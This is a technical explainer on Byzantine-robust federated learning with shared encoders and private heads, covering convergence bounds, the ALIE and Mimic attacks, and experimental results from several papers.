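When the honest participants disagreed strongly, wrong labels at four participants ruined three of the four rules. Mixing repaired most of that damage, even for the trimmed mean, whose proven κ worsens from 3.9 to 11.9 with mixing in this set-up. The constants in these guarantees describe the worst case and are a poor guide to which rule to use. With mixing, the strongest attack still removed 19 to 28 points.

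### Private heads reduce the disagreement

Much of the disagreement arises because participants who need different models have to share one. For example, three honest tasks might have coefficients (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (2, 0), with isotropic inputs. If the common model has coefficients a and task k has coefficients a_k, the gradient of task k is a − a_k. The variance of the three gradients is 1.56 for every choice of a, so training can't reduce it.

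Suppose the tasks share an encoder with one feature, b, and each task fits its own head. If b is off by an angle φ, task k's encoder gradient has length c_k² sin φ cos φ, where c_k is the task's first coefficient, and all three gradients point the same way. Their variance is 0.058 when b is ten degrees off, 0.0006 when it is one degree off and zero when it is correct. The task with inverted labels produces the same gradient as the task with coefficients (1, 0). As the encoder improves, honest updates become more alike, so an attacker's update must be closer to them to avoid detection.

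This works only if the honest tasks share the encoder. If one honest hospital's coefficients are (1, 1), its gradient does not vanish when b reaches (1, 0), so part of the disagreement becomes permanent again.

### The guarantee for a nonlinear encoder

Toso and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in September 2026. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The server sends out the current encoder B.
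2. Each honest participant fits its head on one batch of n examples, with B fixed.
3. It computes the encoder gradient g_k on a second batch and updates a running average, m_k ← βm_k + (1 − β)g_k, which it sends to the server.
4. The server applies a robust aggregator to the running averages and moves B by a step of size η in the opposite direction.

The running average, or momentum, makes honest updates more alike by smoothing out the noise in individual batches. With β = 0.9, it cuts the variance of independent noise to about 5% of its original value.

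The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Every honest task's labels equal a linear head applied to the same nonlinear encoder, plus noise.
- The noise averages zero for every input. This allows random errors in numerical labels but excludes systematic ones.
- Training starts close to the correct encoder and stays close.
- Each participant fits its head exactly, on features that vary in every direction. The honest heads together must also be varied enough to determine the encoder.
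- κ is below a threshold that depends on the problem. A bare majority of honest participants may therefore not be enough, and whether this restriction is necessary remains open.
- Both batches are new in every round, and n exceeds a minimum size.

Write p for the number of encoder parameters, s for the number of weights in a head, σ² for the variance of the label noise and σ_g² for the variance from estimating gradients on small batches. M² is a constant that reflects the overall scale of predictions and noise. Leaving out other constants and logarithms, the squared gradient of the honest participants' expected loss, averaged over T rounds, is at most of the order

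$$\frac{\Delta_0}{\sqrt T}+\kappa\,\frac{M^2p}{n(K-f)}+\kappa\,\frac{\sigma^2\max(p,s)}{n}+\Big(\kappa+\kappa^2+\frac{1+\kappa}{K-f}\Big)\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sqrt T}$$

The Δ₀ term, which measures how far training starts from the solution, and the σ_g² term both shrink with more rounds. The M² term is the error in estimating the encoder from limited data. It shrinks as the honest participants' combined data grow, whether through more participants or more examples.

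Label noise at honest participants remains in the σ² term, which only more examples per participant can reduce, not more rounds or more participants. Random label errors make each honest gradient slightly different, and the amount by which an attacker can shift the result depends on this spread. Adding participants makes the honest average more accurate but does not narrow the spread between individual updates. Mislabelled data at honest participants therefore let attackers shift the result further, even when the errors would average out.

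This term can be large. In the first section's example, 200 hospitals have 25 cases each, with 500 encoder weights and five head weights. If 20 hospitals are Byzantine, p/(n(K − f)) is 0.11, but max(p, s)/n is 20. Each hospital would need 500 new cases per batch to bring the second ratio down to 1. The bound is numerically far from useful for deep encoders. The image encoder in the experiments has more than 300,000 parameters, and each participant has 500 training images. The theorem is useful for showing which errors can vanish, since none of its terms contains a permanent G².

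A second result bounds the prediction error. It multiplies the two data terms by 1 + κ + κ² instead of κ, so they remain even without attackers. Toso and colleagues extend this result to classification with squared loss, provided that the most likely class is always more probable than the next by at least a margin γ. The bound on the share of predictions that differ from the best possible classifier's is proportional to 1/γ². If symmetric flips corrupt 20% of otherwise certain yes-or-no labels, γ falls from 1 to 0.6 and 1/γ² rises from 1 to about 2.8.

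### Results with five attackers

Toso and colleagues compared their method with robust training of one common model. Both used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by either Krum or the trimmed mean. They used three datasets:

- CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, divided among 100 participants who each had only two of the classes.
- FEMNIST, handwritten characters in which each writer is a participant.
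- Exam scores from 139 London schools, where each school is a participant.

Each round combined updates from 50 honest participants and five Byzantine ones, except for the schools, where there were 20 honest participants and five Byzantine ones. In the ALIE ("A Little Is Enough") attack, every attacker sends the honest mean plus 1.5 standard deviations in each parameter, which stays within the range of plausible updates. In the Mimic attack, all the attackers copy one honest participant, so its data count several times.

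| Dataset and attack | One common model | Shared encoder with private heads |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mimic | 46.4–47.2% | 88.5% |
| FEMNIST, ALIE | 73.0–73.1% | 91.9–92.0% |
| FEMNIST, Mimic | 70.3–70.7% | 92.4–92.5% |
| School scores, ALIE | Error 0.76–0.77 | Error 0.63 |
| School scores, Mimic | Error 0.65 | Error 0.63 |

Under every attack and with either of the two aggregators, private heads raised accuracy by 38.3 to 42.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 18.9 to 22.1 on FEMNIST. They reduced the mean squared error on school scores by 3.5% to 17.7%. For comparison, predicting each school's average score gives a mean squared error of 0.88.

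The theorem covers squared loss but not cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The classification figures in the table come from training with cross-entropy, but squared loss gave similar accuracies of about 88% on CIFAR-10 and 94% on FEMNIST.

### How much of the gain is robustness

Private heads would help on these datasets even without attackers. Each CIFAR-10 participant is tested only on its own two classes, so guessing randomly between them would score about 50%, more than the common model achieved. The gain of about 40 points is therefore by itself only weak evidence of resistance to attack.

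Toso and colleagues also compared training with and without an attack on FEMNIST, keeping five Mimic attackers and varying the number of honest participants. With private heads, accuracy stayed near 90% even with ten honest updates per round, and approached the no-attack curve as the number of honest participants grew. The attack therefore did little harm to the private-head model. The common model stayed well below that curve, and its accuracy fell sharply when there were few honest participants. This gap is harder to interpret because it may reflect both the attack and the lack of private heads.

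The school results separate the effects of personalisation and robustness a little better. Changing the attack from Mimic to ALIE raised the common model's error by about 0.11 but the private-head model's by only 0.002. Personalisation alone should give about the same advantage under either attack, so most of the private-head model's advantage under ALIE probably comes from robustness.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Byzantine Resilient Federated Multi-Task Representation Learning*, Le and Moothedath (2025) trained common models and models with private heads under three conditions: no attack, an undefended attack, and a defended attack. The attackers added random noise to the encoder they sent, and the server used the geometric median or Krum as a defence, without mixing. The table gives results for the better of the two defences.

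| Dataset, classes per participant and attackers | Common model: no attack / undefended / defended | Private heads: no attack / undefended / defended |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes, 20 of 100 | 40.1 / 13.4 / 36.4% | 87.7 / 52.1 / 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10, five classes, 20 of 100 | 62.6 / 16.5 / 42.3% | 80.2 / 32.7 / 61.8% |
| CIFAR-10, two classes, 100 of 1,000 | 36.7 / 22.3 / 31.8% | 80.8 / 58.2 / 75.9% |
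| FEMNIST, three classes, 50 of 150 | 50.4 / 17.8 / 38.4% | 76.6 / 35.3 / 55.3% |

In the first row, private heads gained 47.6 points without an attack and 43.9 points when both models were attacked and defended. Since this division of CIFAR-10 resembles the one Toso and colleagues used, most of their gain on that dataset probably comes from personalisation too. In three of the four rows, the defended private-head model lost at least as many points to the attack as the defended common model. The common models had less accuracy to lose, so these results don't show that private heads are less robust, but they don't show the extra robustness that the theory predicts either.

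Random selection of participants may explain some of the loss. Le and Moothedath drew a random 20% of the participants in each round. On FEMNIST, they drew 30 participants, of whom ten were attackers on average. Attackers would make up at least half of the selection in a few of the 200 rounds, and no aggregator is guaranteed to work in such a round. Toso and colleagues avoided this by fixing the number of attackers per round. A real server that samples its participants needs the overall share of attackers to be some margin below one half.

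### When every participant has part of every task

Toso and colleagues assume a good starting encoder. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated PCA and Low Rank Column-wise Sensing* (Singh and Vaswani, 2023) showed how to find one despite attackers when the encoder is linear and the labels are exact. Low-rank column-wise sensing means recovering a table of coefficients, with one column a_k per task, whose columns are all combinations of the same r directions. This is the linear common-encoder model, a_k = Bw_k.

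To get a starting point, each participant estimates the r directions from its own data. Singh and Vaswani's method, Subspace-Median, uses the geometric median to compare the projection matrices of these estimates. It doesn't take a median of the estimates themselves because b and −b describe the same feature, and only their projection matrices are equal. Training then alternates between fitting the heads exactly and taking a gradient step on B, with the geometric median of the participants' gradients in place of their average.

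The method tolerates up to 40% Byzantine participants, who may know all the data and work together. With d measurements, it reaches any chosen accuracy δ using about dr² log(1/δ) examples per participant, counted across all tasks, and each participant sends about dr log(1/δ) numbers in total. Both amounts are of the same order as without attackers. For d = 100 and r = 5, dr² is 2,500, which must still be multiplied by the logarithm and an unspecified constant. In the related problem of finding the main directions of a dataset, Subspace-Median itself needs on the order of dr examples per participant, while a more obvious method, a power iteration with geometric medians, needs d²r².

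These strong guarantees depend on each participant holding some examples from every task, as when several scanners each record part of the same set of images. Honest gradients then differ only by sampling error, so unusual honest tasks are not a problem. Singh and Vaswani state that giving each participant different tasks would require extra assumptions to limit how much the tasks differ. Their result therefore doesn't apply directly to hospitals that each hold one task, and that setting still lacks a robust starting point for a nonlinear encoder. A public pretrained encoder might serve if it is close enough to the right one and has no backdoor.

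### Mistakes that most participants share

Robust aggregation offers no protection when the average of the honest updates is wrong. Suppose that six of nine honest hospitals record mild cases as healthy and the other three record them correctly. For an encoder parameter that helps to separate mild from healthy cases, the six send 0 and the three send 1. The plain average is 0.33, so the encoder still learns something about the distinction. A trimmed mean with f = 3 drops all three 1s, just as it would if they came from attackers, and returns 0.

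Lowering f would keep more of the minority's influence but also let more attackers through. The heads cannot solve the problem either, because each of the six hospitals fits its head to its own wrong labels, which makes its residuals small and its updates look consistent. As in the statistical setting, detecting such an error requires outside information, such as a second diagnosis for a sample of patients at each hospital.

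Attacks that need only small changes are also hard to stop. A trimmed mean would limit the inflated update in the federated Reptile attack, but an attacker who stays within the normal spread of honest updates can make a small harmful change in every round. The guarantees limit the total loss on honest participants' data, and a backdoor may barely affect that loss because those data do not contain its trigger.
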